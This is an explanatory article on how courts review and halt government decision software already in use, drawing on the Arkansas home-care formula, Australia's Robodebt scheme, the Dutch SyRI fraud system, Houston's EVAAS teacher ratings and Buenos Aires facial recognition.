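# How courts stop government algorithms that are already in use

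## What does it mean for a court to stop a government algorithm?

Public bodies in many countries use software to make or guide decisions about individual people. Sometimes the software gets those decisions wrong, or the body had no legal right to use it, and the people affected ask a court to stop it. In February 2016, for example, the Arkansas Department of Human Services in the United States cut Bradley Ledgerwood's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity. According to the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Bradley Ledgerwood* (2017), nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. Under the new method, a program used the answers to a 286-question assessment to sort each person into one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours. A nurse who thought the tier was wrong could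 not change it.

Officials could not explain the figure. Senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers brought the case. The handout gives one side's account, but *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) also found that no one in the state could tell another recipient why her hours had fallen.

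### What counts as an automated decision system

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) defines automated decision systems as technical systems "designed to help or replace human decision making". This definition covers both a program that sets someone's benefit with no official involved and one that only gives an official a score. The report's examples come from policing, child protection, education, immigration and benefits, and include SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system.

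The definition includes systems that most people would not now call artificial intelligence. The Arkansas program applied fixed rules that filled 16 printed pages. Other systems match two databases and flag the people whose records disagree. Few of the systems that judges have halted use machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past examples. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* describes a newer kind of system, being piloted in Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. In the pilot, AI screens requests for treatment, and a clinician at the technology company must review each denial.

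Even a fixed formula, which an expert can work through by hand, can be harder for a court to assess than it seems. Legal Aid of Arkansas recounts that at a federal trial in 2016, the department's software produced a different result for a client than the founder of the method it was supposed to apply.

### From harm to filing

A case starts with harm, but people often do not know for some time that a system caused it. In December 2015 the Arkansas department wrote to its care recipients that their programme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services", but did not mention the formula. Many privacy laws are meant to reveal problems sooner by requiring a data protection impact assessment, a written study of a data system's risks to people, before the system starts. For instance, an agency that planned to match tax records against benefit claims would have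 to write down whose records it would use and what could happen to someone it wrongly flagged.

Before a court will hear a case, the person or group suing must show standing, which is a connection to a harm. An affected individual usually has standing, and an organisation with enough of an interest may have it too. Public Law Project (2019), a British legal charity, gives the example of its own 2013 challenge to changes in the legal aid rules.

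The usual form of action is judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. According to *Judicial review*, a public explainer from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary for England and Wales, the judge looks at how the body reached its decision and will not substitute a better one. The body may then be free to make the same decision again by lawful means. The Arkansas plaintiffs made this kind of claim when they asked the state court to find that the department had adopted the formula without proper public notice, a defect unrelated to whether 32 hours was enough.

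In England and Wales, a claimant must get the court's permission before the case can go to a full hearing, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025). Claimants must ordinarily act promptly and within three months. A judge can extend this deadline for someone who did not know about the decision, provided they acted quickly once they found out. That exception may be important for people affected by a hidden system.

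### Before the judgment

A full hearing can be months away, so claimants often ask for an interim order, a temporary order the court makes before deciding the case. US courts call one common form a preliminary injunction, and Kenyan courts call theirs a conservatory order. In Arkansas, the trial court issued a temporary restraining order twelve days after Ledgerwood and six others sued in January 2017. It forbade the department to reassess those seven people under the formula or reduce their hours.

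To get that order, they had to show that they would probably win and that without it they would suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right. They described going without food and lying in soiled clothes. In England, the claim must instead have a real prospect of success, and the judge then weighs the harm of wrongly refusing the order against the harm of wrongly granting it, including harm to third parties and the public. A claimant who wants the court to make a public body act, rather than hold off, needs a strong case from the start. The public interest in leaving a policy in force may count heavily, and it counts for more when Parliament itself enacted the measure.

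An order stopping software of this kind can affect people outside the case. By the plaintiffs' own figures, the Arkansas formula had cut hours for 47% of recipients by May 2016 and raised them for 43%. The order covered only seven people, so the court did not have to decide what to do about everyone who had gained. A judge who did have to decide might prefer another option open to English courts, which is to bring the full hearing forward instead of dealing with interim relief separately.

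Meanwhile the two sides exchange evidence, usually under a duty to hand over documents and data called disclosure (US lawyers call it discovery). English judicial review largely replaces the ordinary disclosure rules with a "duty of candour". A public body must volunteer all relevant information, including whatever hurts its case, and prepare its evidence "with all the cards face upwards on the table". Judges can order the release of particular documents but rarely find it necessary. The duty works only as well as the body understands its own system. In the Arkansas litigation, Legal Aid of Arkansas reports, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had used to set the hours for each tier, so even a duty of candour could not have produced them.

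### The judgment and what comes after it

The judgment gives the court's conclusions and reasons. The remedy is what the court does about them, and some remedies are much stronger than others.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, backed by penalties for disobedience. On 14 May 2018, the trial court barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the formula for any recipient in the state until the department had properly adopted a rule allowing its use, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*.

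Quashing cancels an official decision or rule so that it has no legal effect; US federal courts call this vacatur. The law then ordinarily treats the decision as if it had never had any force. For claims begun since July 2022, however, English judges can postpone the cancellation, as the High Court did in a 2023 case against Kent County Council. This power is meant for cases where an abrupt stop would itself do serious damage. An agency might well ask for it when payments depend on the software.

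A declaration is a court's formal statement of what the law is, and it doesn't order anyone to do anything. The Arkansas plaintiffs asked for a declaration that the rule behind the formula was invalid. Courts expect public bodies to respect declarations, but according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary guide, nobody can enforce one and ignoring it is not contempt. A British court can make a weaker kind of declaration when it finds that an Act of Parliament conflicts with human rights, and the Act stays in force. If Parliament had written a system into statute, the government could therefore lose on human rights grounds and still lawfully keep the system running.

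Judges can also choose not to grant a remedy. Chambers and Partners' *Public and Administrative Law 2025* (2025), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that an English court may refuse to order a public body to act because of how the order would affect the body's administration.

The government body then has to comply with the order. If it disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt and punish it. Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes* reported such a finding against the Arkansas department in May 2018, though the state's Supreme Court later overturned it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Compliance also requires a fallback, the manual or older process that takes over when a system is off. Ledgerwood's lawyers thought the obvious fallback was to let nurses decide again. The state's Medicaid director received an email ruling that out, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's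 *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*, so for a time the parties disagreed about whether any lawful fallback existed.

The losing side can usually appeal and may ask for a stay, which suspends a court order, usually while the appeal is heard. Courts can also stay proceedings, which pauses the case itself. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court paused the rest of the trial court's case while it considered the department's appeal against the interim order. The seven plaintiffs kept their protection and eventually won the appeal, but the trial was delayed from July 2017 to the following year, and the formula kept setting hours for other people.

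### A ruling, an order and a shutdown

An algorithm may keep running after a court finds it unlawful, because the ruling, the order and the shutdown are separate events. The ruling is the judge's conclusion that the government body broke the law. The order is the command that may follow. The shutdown is the point at which the system stops affecting people, which may not be the date on the order.

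In English procedure, the judgment and the order are separate documents, and legal effect comes from the order. The two sides must try to agree on the order's wording, so an agency that has just lost helps draft the order it will have to obey.

An enforceable order may also leave the software in use. Before the state case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), declined to halt either the assessment tool or the care programme. After a trial that October, it ruled for Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old recipient, because the department's letter had not adequately explained why her hours were falling, and it granted a permanent injunction on that point. It rejected her separate claim that the department lacked ascertainable standards. The department rewrote its letters, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over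 in-home care cuts*, and kept using the formula.

The interim order of February 2017 stopped the algorithm for only seven people in a programme that served about 8,800. The court barred its use statewide in May 2018, but a week later the judge ordered the department to stop for a second time, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Judge* (2018).

A government can also withdraw a system before any judge has ruled. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including hand-coded rules as well as machine learning. Some owners dropped a system within hours of discovering harm, while others let one run for years. The researchers divide a campaign into discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. They too distinguish the decision to end a system from its actual end, and they found that campaigns return to earlier phases. Court cases also do so when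 an agency fixes one defect and claimants then challenge another.

### Speed, information and enforceability

How well a court has stopped a system depends on how soon the harm ended, how much the judge knew about the system, and whether the order had any effect in practice.

A court's speed should be measured from the first harm to the shutdown. Lawyers tend to count from filing to judgment, which makes courts look faster. The Arkansas plaintiffs had an interim order in 12 days, but a recipient outside that group waited more than two years from the formula's introduction in January 2016 until it was barred statewide. A court does well on speed if it protects everyone at serious risk before the system makes its next round of decisions, or at least before the damage becomes permanent. In most public services, that means acting within days or weeks, which in practice requires an interim order.

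A court is well prepared to rule if it has a usable account of how the system reaches its results, figures on its errors, a count of the people it helps and harms, and a witness who can answer questions about these. The judge does not need to read code. Judges can reach a sound legal result with much less information. The Arkansas trial court needed to know only that the public notice had left out the formula. But a judgment on that ground leaves open whether the formula works, and the agency may bring it back after publishing a better notice.

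How enforceable an order is depends partly on its form, since an injunction is easier to enforce than a declaration, and partly on what it contains. It should cover everyone the system affects and be specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the agency had broken it. It should also include a penalty and some way to check compliance, which can be simple. In June 2018, for example, the Arkansas judge ordered the department to publish on its website, month by month, how many people it had failed or refused to reassess since the interim order. Compliance also depends on the government, since one that respects its courts may obey a declaration the same day, while another may fight an injunction for months.

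## How does a faulty system come before a judge?

Courts can act only when someone brings them a case, even if a judge already knows that a benefits program is making mistakes. This is partly because a judge who chose which agencies to pursue would struggle to decide fairly between those agencies and their critics. Courts also have no inspectors and rely on the two sides for evidence. An ombudsman, an official who looks into complaints about public bodies, has more freedom to start an investigation. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, for example, came from an inquiry into cancelled jobseeker payments that Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman began unprompted. But ombudsmen can generally only recommend changes.

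Before a court can help, someone harmed by a faulty system has to know that the system exists, realise that it produced the letter they received, find a lawyer, show standing, and keep the case going until a judge rules. People caught in Australia's Robodebt scheme had trouble with nearly all of these steps. The government raised unlawful debts against about 433,000 of them before it abandoned the scheme's central method in November 2019, which no judge had ordered it to do.

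### How averaging created debts

Robodebt was the public's name for a programme that the Australian government began in July 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Centrelink, the government's benefits agency, works out many payments from the earnings that recipients report each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures cover longer periods. The system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, a step known as income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported, as Murphy (2021) explained in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a Federal Court judgment on a later class action.

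Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, for a total of A$13,000 over 13 fortnights. The job then ends, and the person claims benefit from January to June, correctly reporting no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which puts A$500 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. The person now appears to have hidden A$500 a fortnight for half a year. If a simplified income test ignores the first A$100 a fortnight and reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, the benefit should have been A$200 a fortnight lower. The system therefore calculates a debt of A$2,600, although the person was not overpaid.

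Averaging works for people whose pay is steady all year, but many benefit recipients' pay is not. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the later public inquiry, wrote for Austaxpolicy that students are an obvious problem because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. As early as 2014, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Before Robodebt, staff had seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and some other evidence that the pay had been regular.

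Centrelink wrote to people about the discrepancy and asked them to confirm or update their income, which meant finding payslips and bank statements that were sometimes years old. If they sent nothing or too little, it used the averaged figure. In a pilot in mid-2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond at all. Between the 2017–18 and 2019–20 financial years, the department used averaging to calculate somewhere between 52% and 66% of the scheme's debts.

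By Murphy's figures, the unlawful debts came to at least A$1.763 billion, or roughly A$4,070 per person.

### Finding out that a system exists

Robodebt's first version started in July 2015 and the online version a year later, but public complaints did not increase much until December 2016. Until then, a recipient had little reason to think that thousands of others were getting similar incorrect letters.

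One way to shorten that period is a public register of the automated systems a government uses. Since December 2020 the US federal government has required its agencies to make inventories of their AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 federal memorandum added a duty to notify people, along with opt-outs, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and opt-outs. An agency can therefore list a tool in its inventory without telling the person whose claim the tool affected. The paper also cites a study that found much the same weakness in Canada's federal AI register, which makes systems visible without giving anyone a way to contest them.

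Their own study of North Carolina's rules for the state's use of AI draws on interviews with nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and 49 governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. A framework the state issued in August 2025 requires agencies to keep inventories and notify people whom their AI may affect, but it disclaims any "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable" against the state. A resident who never receives the notice therefore cannot use the framework to demand it.

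North Carolina's July 2026 roadmap recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026, disclosure of AI in benefits eligibility by March 2027, and staff to handle escalated concerns by December 2027. All three were still advisory on 8 September 2026, when the researchers stopped tracking the documents. They found no state rule in force that gave people an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision. One reason they give is that the governor can order agencies to list their systems, but creating a right to sue requires the legislature.

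Applicants for public assistance in North Carolina can still appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing, then a court, and they can read their case file. But as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, a person who does not know that AI was involved has little reason to raise it.

A register limited to AI might also have missed Robodebt, because its central step was a simple average. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry that Whiteford advised, recommended something broader. Departments should state on their websites that they use automated decision-making, explain in plain language how it works, and make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who read Robodebt's rules would have spotted the averaging quickly.

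### Connecting a letter to the software

People who opened a Robodebt letter could see that Centrelink disagreed with them about their income, but it was harder to work out why. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, describes Centrelink's debt calculations as acronym-filled print-outs, laid out for the convenience of the staff entering the data. Terry Carney, a law professor who heard benefit appeals and ruled against Robodebt, is a critic of the scheme, but he had to read the print-outs himself. He contrasts this with a Swedish student benefits programme in which case officers explained discrepancies and let people correct them immediately.

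According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), Deanna Amato saw none of the eight letters Centrelink sent her because they went to an address she had left. She no longer received benefits and had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. She learned of the debt in 2018, when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87. It claimed that she owed A$2,754 over her income from April to June 2012, and it had added a 10% penalty because she had not replied.

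Complaining in public was also risky. According to the Attorney-General's Department, in early 2017 the minister responsible for Centrelink used information about benefit recipients in the media to distract from and discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

### Finding a lawyer

A Federal Court case costs far more than A$4,070, and a claimant who loses may also have to pay the government's costs. For one person with a typical robodebt, hiring a lawyer made no financial sense. Madeleine Masterton and Amato, the two women whose cases mattered most, were both clients of a publicly funded legal service, as Victoria Legal Aid's *Closing chapter crude and cruel robodebt* (2023) records. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider this public interest work when it next decides legal aid funding.

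The class action that followed depended on a private firm, Gordon Legal, which worked on a no-win no-fee basis and promised to pay any costs the court ordered against the claimants. Murphy thought that nobody could have brought the case otherwise, and doubted that a commercial litigation funder would have taken it on. The reasonable legal costs up to the settlement hearing were about A$8.4 million, or about A$13 for each of the roughly 648,000 group members.

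### Showing standing

A person with a debt notice in their own name can easily show standing. This is harder for someone who only suspects that a system affected them, or for an organisation that has no debt of its own. In 2017 the Australian Council of Social Service, a national welfare body, wrote to the minister about averaging and the way the scheme made people disprove their debts. The minister fixed some practical problems but changed neither of these. An organisation would need standing to challenge them in court. Standing was also an issue in the US litigation over SAVE, a federal system for checking people's citizenship.

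Claimants can also lose their stake in a case after they have filed it, if the government gives them what they asked for.

### Keeping the case alive

Someone who disputed a robodebt first had to ask the department to review it, and could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal was not a court, but it could replace an official's decision with its own, and it was much cheaper than going to court. On 8 March 2017, Carney ruled for the tribunal that averaging was unlawful because an averaged figure was not enough evidence of a debt. Under Australia's Social Security Act, a payment becomes a debt to the government "if, and only if" a provision in legislation makes it one, as Victoria Legal Aid later stressed in court.

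The government did not appeal but kept averaging. The ruling cancelled only the debt before the tribunal, so the department could accept it and continue averaging for everyone else. Murphy counted about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging by 30 May 2017. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a later minister put the eventual number at 424 or more, about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. Carney puts the share of robodebts that tribunal members corrected even lower, at 0.05%.

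An appeal would have been risky for the government even if it expected to win. The tribunal's first tier did not publish these rulings. An appeal to the second tier would have made them public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The article also quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department's national manager of appeals accepted that failing to appeal the March ruling meant admitting it was correct. The Royal Commission has since recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier benefits decisions and that agencies bring them to senior officials' attention. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now uses Robodebt to teach agencies to pay attention to tribunal rulings.

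In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that a debt worked out by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging, and it contained an assurance that the way officials assessed income would not change. In January 2017 the acting head of the Department of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had officials drop the request, for fear that the ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. Also in 2017, the Department of Social Services misled the ombudsman about its 2014 advice. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the same department a draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid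 for the draft but never had it finalised. Legal advice is normally confidential, so people fighting their debts could not use the advice the department had received.

Masterton's case gave a court its first real chance to decide whether averaging was lawful. She applied to the Federal Court for judicial review on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. On 27 March, government lawyers wrote in draft advice that she had a good chance of winning on averaging. The department dropped the debt and so avoided a hearing on the question, as InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reported from the inquiry.

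Courts decide live disputes, so an agency may be able to avoid a ruling on its system by cancelling a claimant's debt before the judge decides the case. Once the debt is gone, the judge may have nothing left to decide. The claimant gets what she needed, but everyone else still owes money. The agency has a strong financial reason to do this, since cancelling one debt costs a few thousand dollars and a ruling could put more than a billion at risk. It can also do the same for the next claimant.

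Masterton's claim also gave the department an argument to use against another watchdog. In March 2019 the ombudsman was about to publish a follow-up report with a section on whether Robodebt was legal. The department's head, by then a different person, argued that the section could influence the court and wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain". The ombudsman took the section out. When the draft advice in Masterton's favour arrived two weeks later, the department's head did not correct the statement. The claim never reached judgment, and the Royal Commission found that the real purpose of the department's argument was to avoid scrutiny.

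Amato filed her claim on 6 June 2019. Centrelink then contacted her former employer and her bank, which it could have done at the start. It decided that she had been overpaid A$1.48 and cancelled the rest of the A$2,754 debt. Her case continued, probably because the dispute also covered a penalty Centrelink had charged, the tax refund it had seized, and the interest she was owed on the money.

By then the government had few legal arguments left. The March draft advice in Masterton's case had recommended asking senior counsel, possibly the Solicitor-General, one of the government's top lawyers, for an opinion. Officials took five months to send the request. The opinion, which went against averaging, reached the department on 24 September and the minister on 29 October. Another lawyer advised in October that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

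On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. Six days later it conceded in a letter to the court that Amato's debt, penalty and refund seizure were all unlawful. On 27 November the court made orders by consent, meaning that both sides had agreed the terms and no judge had to decide between them. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* reported that the orders declared the demand for payment invalid and described the conclusion that she owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

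The government had therefore stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt eight days before the court's orders, and nine and a half months after Masterton filed. The two lawsuits still deserve much of the credit, because they forced the government to ask its lawyers a question that officials had avoided for years. Once it had a clear answer, the scheme became very difficult to defend in court. But this depended on the government accepting its lawyers' advice. A government willing to keep cancelling debts one at a time might have kept the scheme running for longer.

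### Class actions and claims by organisations

In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, so the agency cannot end the case by paying off one of them. Gordon Legal filed one against the Australian government on 19 November 2019, the day of the announcement. Australian law also requires a judge to approve any class action settlement. Justice Murphy appointed independent lawyers to argue for the group members' interests and considered objections from 680 of them. He also made a declaration covering group members' debts that rested on averaging alone, whereas the orders in Amato's case had dealt with only one debt.

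The class action did not produce a trial either. The two sides settled in November 2020, on the first day of the hearing, and in 2024 two group members asked for permission to appeal against the settlement, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). Grouping people together also takes time. The parties realised only around June 2020 that the class contained several kinds of debt, some of which did not depend on averaging. Because the claim was mainly about getting money back, it would have been a slow way to stop a system that was still running. The claimants would have needed to ask for an interim order covering the whole group to stop it.

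When an organisation sues in its own name, the agency will find it harder to settle the case early, because there is no debt to cancel. If the organisation challenges the rule behind a system, as Public Law Project did with the legal aid changes in 2013, the agency has to defend the rule or change it. The organisation may also have staff lawyers and records of many similar complaints, which an individual claimant rarely has. Its weak point is standing, the right to bring the case, which an agency that doesn't want to defend its software can spend months disputing.

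## What do judges know about the system?

A claimant who establishes standing still has to show the judge what the software did. The agency usually holds the evidence, but sometimes the vendor withholds it even from the agency. In the Netherlands, a court ruled on a fraud detection system without seeing how it flagged people as suspects. In Idaho, a court learned how many faulty records officials had thrown out while building a formula for care budgets. The claimants won both cases, but only the Idaho court knew enough to say what was wrong with the software.

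### How SyRI picked people out

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "risk indication system") was a tool the Dutch government used to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It grew out of simpler data matching. In the Waterproof project, begun in 2005, officials compared water companies' figures with the living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. Almost no water use at a home might mean that the claimant lived elsewhere with a partner. SyRI got its own legislation in January 2014. By the time of The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), officials had started five projects under that legislation, all in what they regarded as problem districts.

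A SyRI project began when two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment to run the system for them. They could pool 17 categories of data, including records of work, tax, property, debts, pensions, education and health insurance. The court found it hard to think of any personal data that these categories did not cover.

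A foundation called the Benefits Intelligence Agency combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its software then checked the coded records against a risk model, a set of indicators chosen in advance. Each indicator was worth points, with rarer circumstances worth more, and anyone whose total reached a cut-off became a potential hit. For example, if the cut-off were 10, someone who claimed benefits as a single person but received a married couple's healthcare allowance might score 6. A sudden jump in their bank balance might add 5, which would make them a potential hit.

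The foundation decoded the hits and passed them to analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate, who removed the ones that looked like false alarms. For the rest, the minister issued risk reports, each marking a person or company as worth investigating. An agency could not penalise someone based on a risk report alone. But the report could stay on a register for two years, police and prosecutors could ask for it, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned.

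### What the state kept secret

A group of civil society organisations and two individual writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI in March 2018, and a trade union confederation later joined them. The two sides described the system very differently. The claimants called it a dragnet that used deep learning, a kind of machine learning. The state said that it used a simple decision tree to compare existing records.

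At the hearing in October 2019, the judges first asked what SyRI actually was, according to *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State*, an eyewitness report from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University. Christiaan van Veen, who wrote the report, had helped prepare a brief to the court for a United Nations expert who opposed SyRI.

The state refused to disclose the risk model, the indicators or the data it had used in any particular project, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. When the judges pressed for a justification, the state's lawyer returned to the water project and said that people who knew water use was an indicator might leave their taps running. The worry is plausible, since a couple with two registered addresses could run the taps in the empty one. But it is a much weaker reason for withholding the indicators from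 three judges than for not publishing them.

The judges also asked why officials had chosen these neighbourhoods. The lawyer conceded that officials usually had no specific evidence of more fraud there and had picked places where more people received benefits.

### How the court reasoned without the model

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A government may interfere with it only if the law allows the interference, the interference serves a listed purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing, and it is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a fair balance between what the public gains and what individuals lose. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued over whether the state could justify it.

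The court wrote that it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct. It therefore assessed the legislation instead of the software, which it could not read. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, it assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. However, it noted that the legislation would have allowed deep learning, so a later version could have worked very differently without any change in the law.

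The state won several of the arguments that followed. It estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, figures the claimants did not dispute. The court accepted that fraud on this scale justified this type of legislation. The claimants said that SyRI's projects had produced nothing useful, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that the tool worked. It also rejected their claim that officials could collect data at random.

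The SyRI legislation failed the court's fair balance test. Nobody outside the government could check how officials had chosen and validated the indicators, so people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. The court saw a risk that SyRI would treat low income or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud, and it could not tell whether officials had dealt with that risk. The analysts' review did not reassure the court, because their methods were secret too. Each agency also decided for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it started. The state had done one data protection impact assessment for the legislation, before the EU's current privacy rules applied. It could not explain why it had done none for the individual projects, even though there were only five.

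The court found that the law gave nobody an adequate way to check whether SyRI discriminated or whether its risk reports were wrong. It did not find that either was the case. It also wrote that further legal safeguards might make up for the lack of insight into the model, so Parliament could perhaps have kept the indicators secret and appointed an independent inspector to examine them.

### What the judgment declared, ordered and refused

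In the operative (binding) part of its SyRI judgment, The Hague District Court declared that the provisions authorising the system have no binding effect on four of the organisations or on the people whose interests they represent. It did not order the state to halt the system, only to pay legal costs of €3,250.51 and any interest on them. Press reports nevertheless said that the court had "ordered a halt" to SyRI, and *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) also describes the system as "halted". In a summary of the case, the court used the word "halt" only for what the claimants wanted.

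The declaration still removed the state's legal authority to use SyRI on any citizen of the Netherlands, because one of the four organisations, Privacy First, represents them all. The ruling took effect immediately, regardless of any appeal. The government stopped using SyRI, but if it had carried on, the claimants would have had no injunction to enforce.

The court dismissed the claimants' other requests. It would not make the state disclose the risk models from two of the projects, because the claimants could ask for those through a separate administrative procedure. It considered their request to destroy all SyRI data too general. It also left in place a neighbouring provision that allowed agencies to share data to fight fraud without using SyRI.

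The claimants had also asked for a ban on processing personal data in SyRI, which would have come closest to stopping the system. The court treated this as a request by the two writers alone and did not consider it, because neither had shown that SyRI had processed their data and so neither had standing. Hardly anyone could have shown this, since the law did not require officials to tell the people whose data they processed. Without the organisations as claimants, the state's secrecy might have ended the case before the court reached Article 8.

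### A trade secret in Houston

The Houston Independent School District in Texas did not know how its own software worked. From 2011 it rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher whose students' growth was 3 points below average, with a standard error of 1.5, would score −2. A score below −2 put the teacher in the bottom category, although an expert for the teachers saw no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01.

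Teachers could lose their jobs because of these scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS treated its code and methods as trade secrets and would not reveal them to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

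A teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district explained that it would have to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again, which could change every other teacher's report. Judge Stephen Smith pointed out that if one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher could verify her own score only if she had the data behind everyone's.

The US Constitution guarantees people due process, which includes a fair chance to answer the case against them before the government takes away something they have a right to, such as a secure job. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests. The laboratory samples no longer existed, and an appeals court held that the controllers should have had a chance to test them independently. Smith decided that teachers had the same right to test their scores. SAS could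 keep its secrets, but then the district could not use the scores for high-stakes decisions about people's jobs.

The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, so Smith's opinion did not stop a running system. The opinion allowed the due process claim to continue towards trial but was not a final judgment, and the district settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores, the type EVAAS produces, as long as the teachers could not independently test those scores. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) republished a union press release containing these terms. The district also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the national teachers' union AFT.

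The teachers had a stronger case against the secrecy of the scores than against their alleged statistical flaws. Smith dismissed the claim that the scores were bad because the Constitution required only a rational connection between them and the goal of having effective teachers, and he held that governments may use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that EVAAS scores were correlated with effectiveness, if that meant a teacher's effect on test results.

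### What officials did with the cameras in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires facial recognition case depended largely on how officials used the software. In April 2019 the city began checking the faces of people in public places against CONARC, a national database of wanted people. When the system found a match, it raised an alarm and officers went to detain the person, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* describes. Of 1,648 people detained, 141, or about one in twelve, were not wanted, according to the claimants' figures in Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023).

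The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, sued in December 2020. It had already asked the city for information, received part of it and gone to court for the rest. *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. sobre otros procesos incidentales* (2022), an interim order by Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 2, sets out both sides' arguments. ODIA calculated that the system was 53.87% effective by dividing the 1,648 people whom police had brought before the courts by 3,059 alerts. But its count of people ran to 30 October 2019 and its count of alerts only to 15 August, so the true share was probably lower. Claimants often have to build their case from mismatched official figures like these.

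The city blamed data-entry mistakes in CONARC. It said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019, and that the software could identify people who walked past a camera only if they were on the wanted list.

The court examined what officials had done with the system. El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA* reported its finding that they had accessed biometric data, such as face images, on millions of people who were not wanted, including politicians, judges and journalists. The wanted list was supposed to hold about 40,000 people, yet the authorities had made 10 million requests for personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition*. That comes to 250 requests for every person on the list. Source code shows only what a system can do,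 so a judge would probably have missed this without the access records.

In April 2022 Judge Roberto Gallardo ordered the city to suspend the system, which had been off since March 2020, when the city stopped using it during the pandemic. The Buenos Aires court of first instance (2022) reasoned that suspending a system already out of use would not harm the public, while restarting it could do serious harm. La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported that another court removed Gallardo from the case in July.

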